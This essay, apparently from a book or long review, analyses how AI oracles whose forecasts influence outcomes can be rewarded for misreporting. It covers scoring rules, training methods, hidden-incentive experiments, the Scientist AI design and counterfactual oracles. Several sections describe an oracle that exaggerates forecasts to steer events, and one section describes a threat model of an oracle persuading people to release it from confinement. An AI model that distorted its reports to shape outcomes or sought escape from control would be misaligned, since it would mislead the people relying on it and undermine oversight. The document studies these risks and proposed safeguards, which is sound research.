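Choosing only questions with a single, harmless self-consistent answer does not solve the problem. Suppose the chance of a run on another bank is 0.2 for any forecast up to 0.2, and each further increase of 0.1 in the forecast adds 0.097 to that chance. The only fixed point is 0.2. But a forecast of 1 raises the chance to 0.976 and scores 0.952, while the honest forecast of 0.2 scores 0.68. Oesterheld and colleagues use a map of this shape to prove that when the slope can be close to 1, the highest-scoring forecast can lie almost at the opposite end of the scale from the only fixed point.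 Such a forecast is nearly accurate, but it does harm through the outcome it produces.

### How inaccurate the best forecast can be

The formula for the error also implies that, under the quadratic score, the error is at most L/2, where L is the Lipschitz constant of f (its maximum steepness). This is because no forecast is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. If L is 0.3, the error is at most 0.15. The error reaches this maximum for a bank whose f has a slope of 0.3 and a fixed point of about 0.79, where the highest-scoring forecast is 1 and the resulting chance of a run is 0.85.

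If L is below 1, the distance between the best forecast and the fixed point is at most the limit on the error divided by 1 − L. When L is 0.3, this is about 0.21, and the best forecast for the same bank is that far from the fixed point. As L approaches 1, this limit grows until it no longer rules out any forecast.

Oesterheld and colleagues checked these limits with simulations of yes/no questions, using straight-line reaction maps with slopes from 0 to 1. Up to a slope of 0.5, the largest error they found equalled the theoretical limit. At steeper slopes the largest error fell, because the true chance then ends up close to nearly any announcement. If the slope is 0.6 and the only fixed point is 0.5, the oracle does best by announcing either 0 or 1. The true chance is then 0.2 or 0.8, and either announcement scores 0.6, while the honest announcement of 0.5 scores 0.5.

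They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes. For each question, they drew five random probability distributions, one for each outcome that the oracle might announce as certain. A forecast that divided its probability among several outcomes produced a mixture of these distributions, weighted by the forecast's probabilities. They generated 1,000 such questions and searched for the best forecast under the quadratic score, abandoning 52 searches that took more than two minutes.

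In the remaining 948 cases the average inaccuracy was 0.100, and the middle half of cases lay between 0.042 and 0.138. These figures are straight-line distances between two lists of five probabilities. For example, a forecast that gives one outcome about 7 percentage points too much and another 7 points too little has an inaccuracy of about 0.1. The average distance from the fixed point was larger, at 0.152. Inaccuracy correlated more strongly with the fixed point's distance from an even split between the five outcomes (0.41) than with the strength of the reaction (0.31).

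The average of 0.100 is not an estimate of how inaccurate real AI forecasts are. The simulations use random linear maps that give the oracle a lot of influence, since announcing a different outcome as certain produces an unrelated distribution. People would react much less to most real forecasts, and their reactions may jump or level off. The simulations do show that substantial misreporting can occur without carefully constructed examples, at least when forecasts affect outcomes this much.

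### Rules that keep forecasts close to honest

The error is small if the stake g(p) is always small compared with its rate of change, g′(p). An exponential function has this property. If g(p) = e^(Kp), with K constant, then g(p)/g′(p) is 1/K at every forecast, and the error is at most L/K. So for yes/no questions, designers who know a limit L on the slope of f can make the best forecast as accurate as they like by choosing a large enough K. For the bank with f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p, setting K to 30 lowers the best forecast from 0.675 to about 0.614, and the chance of a run is then about 0.604.

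The drawback is that the penalty for the same error varies enormously with the true probability. With K at 30, overstating a true probability of 0.9 is penalized about 26 billion times as heavily as overstating a true probability of 0.1 by the same amount. The newspaper's bank has a steeper reaction map, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 there requires a K of about 124, which raises the ratio to roughly 10 to the power of 43. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that paying a human expert this way could mean offering millions of dollars near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI system trained with the rule might forecast badly wherever the penalties for error were small.

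They also prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this drawback. As the permitted error shrinks, the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties for the same small misreport grows exponentially. For reaction maps with slopes of up to 1, and counting only probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, the ratio must be at least 7 for an error below 0.01 and above 10^20 for an error below 0.001.

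For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction map with a given limit on its slope. The earlier example has three outcomes: no run, a run that the bank survives, and a run that destroys it. Here G is a bowl above the triangle of possible forecasts. The oracle can misreport along a contour of the bowl, for example by shifting probability from one kind of run to the other. If depositors respond in a way that makes the outcome more predictable, the true probabilities move up the side of the bowl and the oracle gains.

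When there are only two outcomes, a rule can deter misreporting by making G bend sharply in the one direction that forecasts can move. In the triangle, it would also have to make every contour bend sharply, and a contour that encloses a large area cannot do that along its whole length. The proof by Oesterheld and colleagues uses this fact to show that some error is unavoidable. When L is small, the error it establishes is only about 0.013 × L, so if L is 0.1 the proof rules out only guarantees tighter than about 0.001. The true minimum error may be higher.

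### Which self-consistent answer scores best

Suppose a rule did make the oracle report only self-consistent answers. Its expected score for announcing a fixed point p would be G(p), and since G curves upwards, a fixed point that lies between two others always scores less than at least one of them. So no strictly proper rule makes 0.6 the best answer for the newspaper's bank. By the same reasoning, when there are more than two outcomes, a fixed point that is a mixture of others is never the best answer.

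The scoring rule also determines which extreme forecast the oracle gives. The quadratic score treats 0.1 and 0.9 alike, but under the exponential rule G rises with p, so an oracle would give a forecast close to 0.9 and the bank would probably suffer a run. If the newspaper had asked "Will the bank avoid a run?", the same rule would have rewarded a high probability of avoiding one, and the bank would probably have survived. The wording of the question would have determined what happened to the bank, even though both forecasts were almost perfectly honest.

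Designers can't fix this by making every honest answer earn the same reward. G would then be flat and every forecast would have the same flat line, so the oracle would earn the same reward whatever it announced and whatever happened. Any rule that grades each forecast against one outcome and rewards accuracy therefore also rewards some self-consistent answers more than others.

Boeken and colleagues avoid this limitation by grading a forecast against two or more outcomes. Their method estimates how inaccurate the forecast was and leaves out the penalty for uncertainty. Suppose the newspaper prints the same forecast p for two similar banks. The method counts a run as 1 and no run as 0, subtracts p from each result, and multiplies the two differences to get the penalty. If each bank has a run with probability f(p), independently of the other, the expected penalty is (f(p) − p)². This is zero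 at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The expected penalty for the newspaper's oracle would be about 0.003 if it printed 1 and zero if it printed 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9. The oracle would therefore have a reason to be honest, but something other than the penalty would have to determine which honest answer it gave.

The method needs repeated outcomes under the same announcement, so it can't be used for one-off events. It also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is a strong assumption for banks because panic spreads. If the two banks always fail or survive together, the second outcome adds no information. The expected penalty is then the same as for the ordinary quadratic score, up to scale, and the predictor again has an incentive to print 1.

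### Beliefs that affect their own truth

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem in which the belief itself, rather than an announcement, changes the facts. Epistemic decision theory evaluates degrees of belief by expected accuracy, much as ordinary decision theory evaluates actions by their expected results. Oesterheld and colleagues note that Hilary Greaves described several cases in 2013 in which outcomes depend on a person's beliefs.

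In one of them, Emily can plainly see a child playing in front of her. More children, say ten, are in a summerhouse nearby and can read her mind. If Emily is certain that the first child is there, each of the others comes out to play with probability 0.5. If she is certain that the first child is not there, all the others come out. Under the quadratic score, believing the truth earns Emily 1 point for the first child and 0.5 for each of the others, a total of 6. Believing the falsehood loses her 1 point for the first child and earns her 1 for each of the others, a total of 9.

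Few people would call it rational for Emily to disbelieve in a child she can see, no matter how much this improves the accuracy of her other beliefs. Greaves compared several versions of epistemic decision theory, including one that counts only what a belief causes and one that also counts what it is evidence for. A variant of the causal version gave sensible verdicts in most cases but not all.

Emily would have to deceive herself, but an oracle can calculate that the chance of a run is 0.6225 while reporting 0.675, so it only has to mislead its readers. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that the problem arises with a single probability, whereas Greaves's characters knowingly adopt a false belief only in cases involving several propositions. But Emily's case suggests that an oracle rewarded for its total score on many questions could gain by giving a badly wrong forecast about one bank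 if this made ten others more predictable.

### How strong the incentive is

These results about misreporting assume that the oracle chooses its announcement to maximise its expected score, and that it knows how people will react. If it is unsure about their reaction, f(p) stands for its average expectation. The results would not apply to a system that prints whatever it expects to happen, without considering which announcement would score higher.

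The incentive also varies in strength. For the bank with a slope of 0.3, the highest-scoring forecast beats the honest one by only 0.0045 points. A system learning by trial and error would have to print each forecast for about 30,000 similar banks before the difference reached two standard errors. For the newspaper's bank, a forecast of 1 beats a forecast of 0.9 by 0.072 points, and about 340 banks for each forecast would be enough. A system that already understood how depositors behave could calculate the advantage without any trials.

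## What training does to a predictor that can influence outcomes

Whether training produces a predictor that maximises its expected score depends on whether the training method counts the effect of a forecast on the outcome.

Suppose a predictor announces p, and consider what a slightly higher announcement would do to its expected score. If g(p) is again the predictor's stake in the event, the score changes at a rate of

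g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The part before the plus sign, the accuracy part, is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so a learner that follows it moves towards accuracy. The part after the plus sign is the gain from changing the outcome. In the bank-run example, the newspaper's forecast of 0.9 is correct once printed, so the accuracy part is zero. Under the quadratic score, the other part is 1.6 × 0.64, or about 1.02. A learner that follows both parts therefore raises its forecast to 1, while one that follows only the accuracy part stays at 0.9.

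Ordinary training on recorded outcomes follows only the accuracy part. If the newspaper prints 0.7 and a run follows, the training software records a 1. It then calculates how the score would have changed if the forecast had been slightly higher and the outcome had still been 1. This calculation leaves out any effect a higher forecast would have had on the chance of a run. In their essay on such oracles, Treutlein and Hudson call this a stop-gradient. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to a model most improves its score, and a stop-gradient treats f(p) as a fixed number when that direction is calculated.

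### Repeated retraining

Developers often retrain a model when the data changes. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) asked what happens when the model itself causes the change. In their procedure, developers publish a model's forecasts, collect the outcomes that follow, find the model that best fits those outcomes, and repeat the process with the new model.

After the newspaper prints p for many similar banks, a share f(p) of them suffer runs, so the best forecast for those outcomes is f(p). Retraining therefore produces the same numbers as the editor's corrections. A first forecast of 0.3 leads to 0.246, 0.195, 0.155, 0.127 and 0.112, and eventually to 0.1, while a first forecast of 0.7 eventually rises to 0.9.

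The editor corrected drafts on paper, but retraining requires the newspaper to print every number and wait for depositors to react. If the newspaper covers 100 such banks in each round, about 84 bank runs occur in the first five rounds when the first printed number is 0.3, and about 380 when it is 0.7.

If developers train the first model on years in which the newspaper printed no forecasts, its first forecast for each bank will be the baseline. Retraining would then move the forecast to 0.1 for banks with a baseline of 0.55 and to 0.9 for banks with a baseline of 0.65. A small difference between the banks becomes a large one, and every check along the way shows the forecasts becoming more accurate.

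According to Perdomo and colleagues, retraining converges from any starting point to a single performatively stable model if ε is less than γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, meaning that moving the model's parameters by a distance d moves the distribution of the data by at most ε × d. The loss is the penalty that training minimises; β limits how fast its slope can change, and γ is the least amount by which it curves upwards. Under this condition, each round of retraining leaves at most a fraction εβ/γ of the remaining distance to the stable model.

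For one yes/no question and a squared-error loss, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the Lipschitz constant L of the reaction map. The condition then becomes L < 1, the same as in Banach's theorem, which Perdomo and colleagues use in their proof. The newspaper's bank does not meet this condition, so the theorem does not rule out two different end points. When each round supplies only a limited sample, the guarantee is only that the model will end up near the stable one, and it requires ε to be below half of γ/β.

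They also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one example, the loss is the outcome multiplied by the model's parameter, which must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is ε times the parameter that the developers last used. The only stable parameter is 0. But this loss has no curvature, so the best response is −1 to any positive outcome and 1 to any negative one. Retraining from anywhere except 0 therefore ends up alternating between −1 and 1 forever, however small ε is.

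A survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares the convergence theorem to the results of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. Their forecaster had to be able to make a perfect private forecast, but retraining doesn't require one. Retraining also doesn't require knowing f in advance, which answers part of Palacio-Vera's objection. However, the early forecasts affect people before retraining converges. The theorem also assumes that f stays the same, although it may shift as readers' trust grows.

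Keeping old data can help retraining converge when it would otherwise alternate between predictions. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems than training on the latest data alone. Take the bank with f(p) = 1 − p, where retraining alternates between 0.3 and 0.7. Runs follow 70% of the time when the newspaper prints 0.3 and 30% of the time when it prints 0.7. A model trained on both rounds together predicts 0.5, the fixed point.

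### Learning in small steps

Most machine-learning systems improve through many small adjustments rather than by finding the best model anew each time. Treutlein and Hudson show that with a strictly proper scoring rule and a stop-gradient, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. They describe a game in which one part of an oracle chooses the forecast p that scores best given a belief q about the event, and the other part adjusts q to match f(p). The game is in equilibrium, meaning neither part can do better by changing alone, only when p = q = f(p).

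Training in small steps reaches some fixed points that full retraining misses. Full retraining converges to a fixed point only if the slope there is between −1 and 1, but small enough steps need only a slope below 1. For f(p) = 1 − p, suppose each step moves the forecast a tenth of the way towards the observed frequency. A forecast of 0.3 then rises to 0.34, then 0.372, and continues towards 0.5. If there is no fixed point, the forecast never settles. The school's forecast would hover around 0.7, because the graduation rate is 0.8 when the forecast is lower, which pulls it up, and 0.6 when the forecast is higher, which pulls it down.

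The newspaper's forecast ends up in different places depending on the method:

| How the forecast changes | Starting at 0.3 | Starting at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Full retraining on the latest outcomes | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Small steps with a stop-gradient | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Small steps that count the forecast's effect | 0.03 | 1 |
| A search for the best score over all forecasts | 1 | 1 |

Treutlein and Hudson see two advantages in a stop-gradient. The oracle reports what it expects to happen, and it doesn't select the outcome that would give it the highest score. They still consider an oracle safest if it only predicts things it cannot influence, because an oracle trained with a stop-gradient may reach a bad fixed point. For the newspaper's bank, a stop-gradient keeps the oracle from exaggerating its prediction from 0.9 to 1, but this lowers the chance of a run only from 0.946 to 0.9, a much smaller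 effect than that of the starting point.

### How influence-seeking could return

The stop-gradient result depends on software that adjusts the forecast while holding the recorded outcome fixed. Many reinforcement-learning methods instead try different forecasts, record each one's score, and make the high-scoring ones more frequent. Those scores include the forecast's effect on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson point out that such methods lead to the performatively optimal forecast, which is 1 for the newspaper's bank.

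*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) lists several other ways this could happen. A model might learn to compare possible answers by the score it expects each to earn. On historical data this gives the same forecasts as honest reporting, because no answer can change an outcome that has already happened. The training data therefore would not distinguish this model from an honest one. If a newspaper later printed the model's answers, they could then affect the outcomes, and the same method would favour exaggeration.

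Choosing among finished models can also favor predictors that influence outcomes. Suppose ten newspapers use different models, all trained with a stop-gradient, and after a year they all switch to whichever model had the best record. A model that happens to print 1 for banks like the one in the example averages 0.892 points, while models that print 0.1 or 0.9 average 0.82. The newspapers therefore all switch to the exaggerating model, even though no step in its training rewarded it for influencing banks. Competition between companies could have the same effect without anyone intending it.

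### The 2020 experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests of the selection route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive hidden if the learner would not act on it even with unlimited training. They asked whether changing the training method, but not the performance measure, could reveal such an incentive.

In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if the second prediction is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. A second prediction just above 0.5 therefore raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 at the current step but lowers it at the next.

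The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by half a point and lowers the next round's by a full point. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only the current reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect.

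Ordinary learning algorithms nearly always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current performance for future performance. A learner that had cooperated earlier had a higher score by the time the selection step compared learners, so that step copied it.

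A learner trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, without any selection step. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so cooperating now was correlated with having cooperated before, and hence with higher rewards. It learned from this correlation, even though cooperating now cannot change the previous move.

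Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each sacrifice. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary algorithms in most settings, although with ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The equivalent for the newspapers would be to move each model to a different group of banks before its forecasts took effect.

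The remedy did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, where showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also shifted users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The user base typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Selection increased these shifts only among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner must be fairly accurate before it can benefit from its influence.

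These learners were tiny, and the researchers designed the environments to reward influence. The experiments show that a harmless-looking change in training can reveal such an incentive, but they do not measure how often this happens in large systems.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) also encode information about much later tokens when they have to find a path through a graph. So training a model one step at a time does not guarantee that it will be short-sighted. But this planning concerns the model's own later output, not how readers will react to it.

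*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether consequences described in a prompt change the quality of a model's written work. When the prompt said that good work would help a harmful cause, the result beat work written for an ordinary competition in only 40.5% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 35.7% to 45.3%). The effect was largest for grant abstracts, which won only 29.9% of comparisons, and it remained after the researchers excluded outright refusals. Language models can therefore respond to the consequences of their answers, at least when a prompt states them. But the test involved no forecasts, and the models had probably learned in training to avoid helping such causes, so it is weak evidence that a model would distort a forecast to gain accuracy.

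### Three predictors that fit the same data

In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Hudson and Treutlein consider an oracle trained on historical data and then deployed where people read its answers. They distinguish predictors by which connections between their answers and the world they take into account. A consequence-blind predictor ignores all such connections. A causal predictor accounts for the effects of its answer. An acausal predictor also accounts for what its answer reveals about other things, such as the answers that copies of it are giving elsewhere.

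Suppose two newspapers use copies of the same oracle, and each reaches half the depositors of a bank. If they print p₁ and p₂, the chance of a run is 0.42 + 0.15p₁ + 0.15p₂. When both print the same number, this is the same as the earlier bank with f(p) = 0.42 + 0.3p. With the quadratic score, the three predictors print different forecasts:

| Predictor | What it counts | Both papers print | Chance of a run |
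|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind | Neither paper's influence | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Causal | Its own paper's influence | 0.627 | 0.608 |
| Acausal | Both papers' influence | 0.675 | 0.6225 |

The causal predictor treats the other paper's forecast as fixed, so it behaves as if its influence were half as strong. The acausal predictor takes into account that its copy will print the same forecast, so it exaggerates as much as a single oracle with the whole readership. The consequence-blind predictor here has information about what the papers will print but doesn't take into account that it is choosing the forecast.

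On records from years when neither newspaper printed forecasts, all three announce the observed frequency of runs. They earn the same score on every example, so developers can't use such data, however much they have, to determine which one they have trained. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* makes a similar argument about time. A predictor might optimize the accuracy of each answer separately, or its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever receive. The second kind could raise its total by giving an answer that leads people to ask it many easy questions. For instance, a bank that has collapsed is easier to forecast than one that is struggling.

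Hudson and Treutlein think full consequence-blindness is unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely. However, they suggest that training might favour predictors that simply report their probability estimates. A predictor has to estimate probabilities whether or not it reports them honestly, and maximising a score takes additional computation that brings no improvement on historical data. This is plausible for a system trained only to forecast, but less plausible for one that has already learned to plan in other training, since it would already be able to do the extra computation.

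A consequence-blind predictor may also face a difficulty because, if it models the newspaper accurately, it has to predict what the newspaper's oracle will print, which is its own answer. Hudson and Treutlein suggest replacing that oracle, inside the predictor's model of the world, with a simpler one that gives fixed answers, which makes the question grounded. If the simpler oracle always gives 0.5, the predictor in the example answers 0.57, and printing that makes the chance of a run 0.591. The answer is unique, but it is about two percentage points too low.

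### The Scientist AI design

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes controlling both the training signal and the choice between self-consistent answers. Its Scientist AI has a predictor, Q, which estimates the probability that a statement y is true given a context x. Separate code, called the scaffold, controls what the system releases.

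Developers train Q on a fixed set of records. The ideal answer to each query is its Bayesian posterior, the probability reached by starting from a broad distribution over possible explanations of the world and updating on all the records. The records distinguish facts from claims. In Merton's parable, developers would record "a depositor said the bank was insolvent" as an observed event and treat "the bank was insolvent" as a hypothesis for Q to assess. Q is meant to explain what people write, including what they write about their goals, without imitating it.

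The central rule is that training must not reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause. This excludes reinforcement learning on real outcomes and the selection step in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Developers who have saved several versions of Q may choose between them only by their performance on the fixed data. They may later add the observed effects of released answers to a larger dataset, but only as ordinary records for a new training run.

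Q also learns to treat released answers as interventions. It must be able to answer queries such as "What is the chance of a run, given do(the newspaper prints 0.9)?" Setting the answer this way may change Q's estimates about the future but not about the past. Developers could teach this by staging small situations in which a prediction affects the outcome and adding the results to the training data.

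The scaffold then looks for an answer q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)).

This is the condition f(p) = p, with Q's estimate in place of the true reaction map. For the newspaper's bank, an accurate Q would give the scaffold the three solutions 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted probability of harm. Under that criterion, it would print 0.1. Heitzig's design uses a fixed mathematical rule instead.

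This division of labour makes exaggeration harder. A score-maximising oracle gets a 1 into the newspaper by outputting it. Q only estimates how depositors react to a printed number, so to get the same result it would have to estimate falsely that a printed 1 makes a run certain and that a printed 0.1 does not lead to a 0.1 chance of one.

If no solution exists, the scaffold may print an answer that comes as close as possible, but the exact criterion matters. In the school example, printing 0.7 misses the pupil's true chance by 0.1, and printing 0.699 misses it by 0.101. A scaffold that minimised the error would print 0.7, and the school would not pay for tutoring. Printing 0.699 instead would add only 0.001 to the error and would raise the pupil's chance of graduating from 0.6 to 0.8.

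Before an answer is released, a guardrail compares the predicted risk of harm with and without it, measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.05 if the newspaper prints nothing and 0.1 if it prints a forecast of 0.1. Printing the forecast increases the log-odds by about 0.75, so with a limit of 0.5 the newspaper would print nothing. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, but acknowledge that cases where silence carries its own risk need separate analysis. One such case is a newspaper whose readers notice which banks are missing from its list.

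### Accurate forecasts that steer

Bengio and colleagues give an example in which accuracy places almost no limit on an oracle's influence. A number moves up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it moves up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Every forecast in that range is therefore self-consistent. An oracle could make the number drift to 10 and stay nearby, with every forecast exactly right, by publishing 0.75 whenever the number is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

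To exclude this, they require training to be consequence-invariant. Roughly, if we can swap possible futures without changing the past or the prior probabilities, training must treat a predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. In the example, we can swap up and down. A predictor with this symmetry must push the number up at −5 as strongly as it pushes it down at 5, so it cannot steer towards 10 from every position. It can still steer towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection also depends on such symmetries existing, and there is no obvious one that swaps a bank run with no bank run.

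### The safety bound

Training never reaches the ideal posterior exactly, so Bengio and colleagues also ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor. They choose a harmful event in advance and call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, with the guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of that event by more than a set limit compared with never answering.

They then sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C is the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. The bound is

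probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

In every band the share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million at any point in training.

The result therefore depends on whether R and C are small. The argument for a small R is that serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users to cause such harm. If one predictor in a hundred made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But without independence the share could be far larger, because a single learned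 habit, such as understating the risk of gradual influence, could produce all 10,000 errors. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

The argument for a small C is that training gets no signal about a prediction's consequences, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Developers can partly test both claims by training many predictors and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many dangerous predictors would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

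The bound also requires a neutral prior and dataset, and a guardrail that would be adequate even with a perfect predictor, since many acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. It does not cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes due to missing data, or interactions between several predictors. It barely applies to a single bank run, which one forecast can cause without any error, because a forecast of 0.9 becomes accurate once printed. In that case, the protection comes from the scaffold's choice of 0.1.

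### Objections to the design

The most direct objection is that any capable system trained to reduce its errors might learn to make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues reply that an answer cannot change a fixed dataset, so influencing the world never reduces the training loss. This is convincing for a single training run, but over a series of runs it depends on how developers choose which designs to keep. If a company keeps designs whose released forecasts did well and abandons those whose forecasts did badly, it is again selecting predictors by the consequences of their answers. Bengio and colleagues' proposal forbids this, but no rule inside one company's training process can stop customers from choosing between companies on the same basis.

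Another objection is that historical data are consistent with all three of Hudson and Treutlein's predictors. Bengio and colleagues do not discuss that classification, but their design partly addresses the objection. The training target covers queries about the effects of released answers, so in principle a predictor that distorts those effects has a higher loss, even if it predicts past data perfectly. How much this helps depends on how well Q learns to answer such queries from records in which its own answers had no effect.

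A system might also represent one thing internally and report another. Researchers call the problem of finding out what it represents "eliciting latent knowledge". The Scientist AI includes an explainer, which proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language. For the bank, these might include "many depositors will read the forecast" and "the central bank will lend enough cash". Q assigns each statement a probability, and these probabilities feed into the final answer. An auditor could then see which step made a run seem likely. A plausible explanation that did not support its conclusion would raise the training loss. Bengio and colleagues accept that this solves only part of the problem, because Q may also rely on internal representations that no sentence expresses.

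Exact Bayesian calculation is impossible on this scale, so Q will make mistakes. One reply is that approximation errors give the system no reason to steer events, and that the scaffold can allow wider safety margins or withhold answers when Q is uncertain. But near a steep part of a reaction map, ordinary mistakes can have large effects. If Q overestimated the chance of a run by 0.03 at every forecast, the lowest solution for the newspaper's bank would move from 0.1 to about 0.16. If it overestimated by 0.06, with its estimates capped at 1, the two lower solutions would disappear, leaving 1 as the only self-consistent answer the scaffold could find.

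## Asking what would happen if nobody read the answer

The Scientist AI design needs a good estimate of how people will react to every possible answer. An older proposal, from *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), avoids this need by asking the oracle what would happen if nobody ever read its answer. That question has one correct answer, the baseline, so the oracle doesn't have several self-consistent answers to choose from.

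Armstrong and O'Rourke made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, reasoning that a design that is safe under them should also be safe for weaker systems. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and cares only about its reward. At least one answer it could give would persuade people to release it from confinement, which would earn it the maximum reward. An ordinary oracle of this kind gives that answer whatever the question.

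### The counterfactual oracle

Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove the incentive to manipulate people, but also any incentive to answer well. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to hide a few answers at random and reward only those. For the newspaper, it would work like this:

1. The newspaper asks for the chance that the bank will suffer a run by Friday.
2. The oracle answers p, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
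3. A random draw decides, with a chance of perhaps 1%, whether to erase the answer.
4. If the draw does not erase it, the newspaper switches the oracle off with a reward of zero and then prints p.
5. If the draw erases it, nobody ever sees p. An automated grader waits until Friday, checks whether there was a run, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule.

The reward is I × S(F, p), where I is 1 if the draw erases the answer p and 0 otherwise, F is 1 if there is a run and 0 if not, and S is the scoring rule. If the newspaper prints p, the reward is 0 whatever happens to the bank, so the oracle gains nothing by frightening depositors. If the draw erases p, depositors cannot react to it, so the reaction map is constant and the usual argument for honesty holds. The oracle's best answer is therefore the chance of a run given that nobody reads the answer.

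Random erasure also avoids the problem that declining to answer can itself reveal information. Depositors who notice that a bank is missing from the newspaper's list learn nothing about the bank's condition, because the omission was random.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company had a baseline profit, from 0 to 25, which it made if nobody saw the prediction. If the prediction was public, the company made 70% of its baseline plus 60% of the predicted profit. A company with a baseline of 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network publicly predicted 6. The network learned only from cases in which nobody saw its prediction, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error on public predictions stayed above zero, because publishing a perfect prediction of the baseline makes the actual profit 30% higher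 than predicted. For the company with a baseline of 6, the only public prediction that would have come true was 10.5.

Later versions change how the oracle learns or plans. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, showed that the design does not need a reward. A system that predicts the next observation from earlier ones can receive a special symbol whenever its answer is erased, and developers can then ask for its prediction given that symbol. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an oracle that plans as if nobody will see its answer, so developers never have to hide a real one. But without hidden answers, they have no cases for checking how well it models a world where nobody reads the answer.

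### A bank with a baseline of 0.3

Suppose the chance of a run on the newspaper's bank is 0.3 if the newspaper prints nothing. A well-trained counterfactual oracle answers 0.3. When the newspaper prints this, the chance falls to f(0.3) = 0.246, so the answer, which would have been correct if nobody had read it, is now 5.4 percentage points too high. The bank is still far better off than with an oracle that maximises its score on printed forecasts, which would answer 1.

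The answer may not stay at 0.3 if the newspaper asks every week. Suppose depositors go by the last forecast they saw. If the draw erases the second week's answer, they still remember the 0.3 from the first week, so the chance of a run is 0.246, which is now the correct counterfactual answer. Printing it lowers the chance to 0.195, which becomes the third week's answer, and the forecasts continue towards 0.1. For a bank with a baseline of 0.65, the same process leads towards 0.9. No reward favours either result, but honest answers can push a bank towards a run. To prevent this drift, the newspaper would have to erase a whole series of forecasts together.

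### Heitzig's objection

Heitzig objects that the premise of a counterfactual question is false by the time anyone reads the answer, and that the reader knew when asking that it would be. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer "describes the wrong world". A depositor deciding whether to withdraw money needs to know the chance of a run now that the forecast is in the newspaper, and that chance is 0.246.

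The best reply is that people often consult an oracle to decide whether to change an outcome, so they need to know what would happen if they didn't intervene. In the tutoring example, the counterfactual answer of 0.6 is the pupil's correct chance of graduating without help, and it stops being true only because the school makes good use of it by paying for tutoring. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* similarly points out that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we want its predictions to prevent what they describe.

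Sometimes people want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer. In a 2019 forum post titled *Contest*, Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask an oracle. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best questions for a counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Suppose a laboratory asks what solution its researchers would find in the next month if they never saw the oracle's answer. Once they read the answer, they no longer need to do the work, so it is false as a forecast of what they will do, but the solution is just as good.

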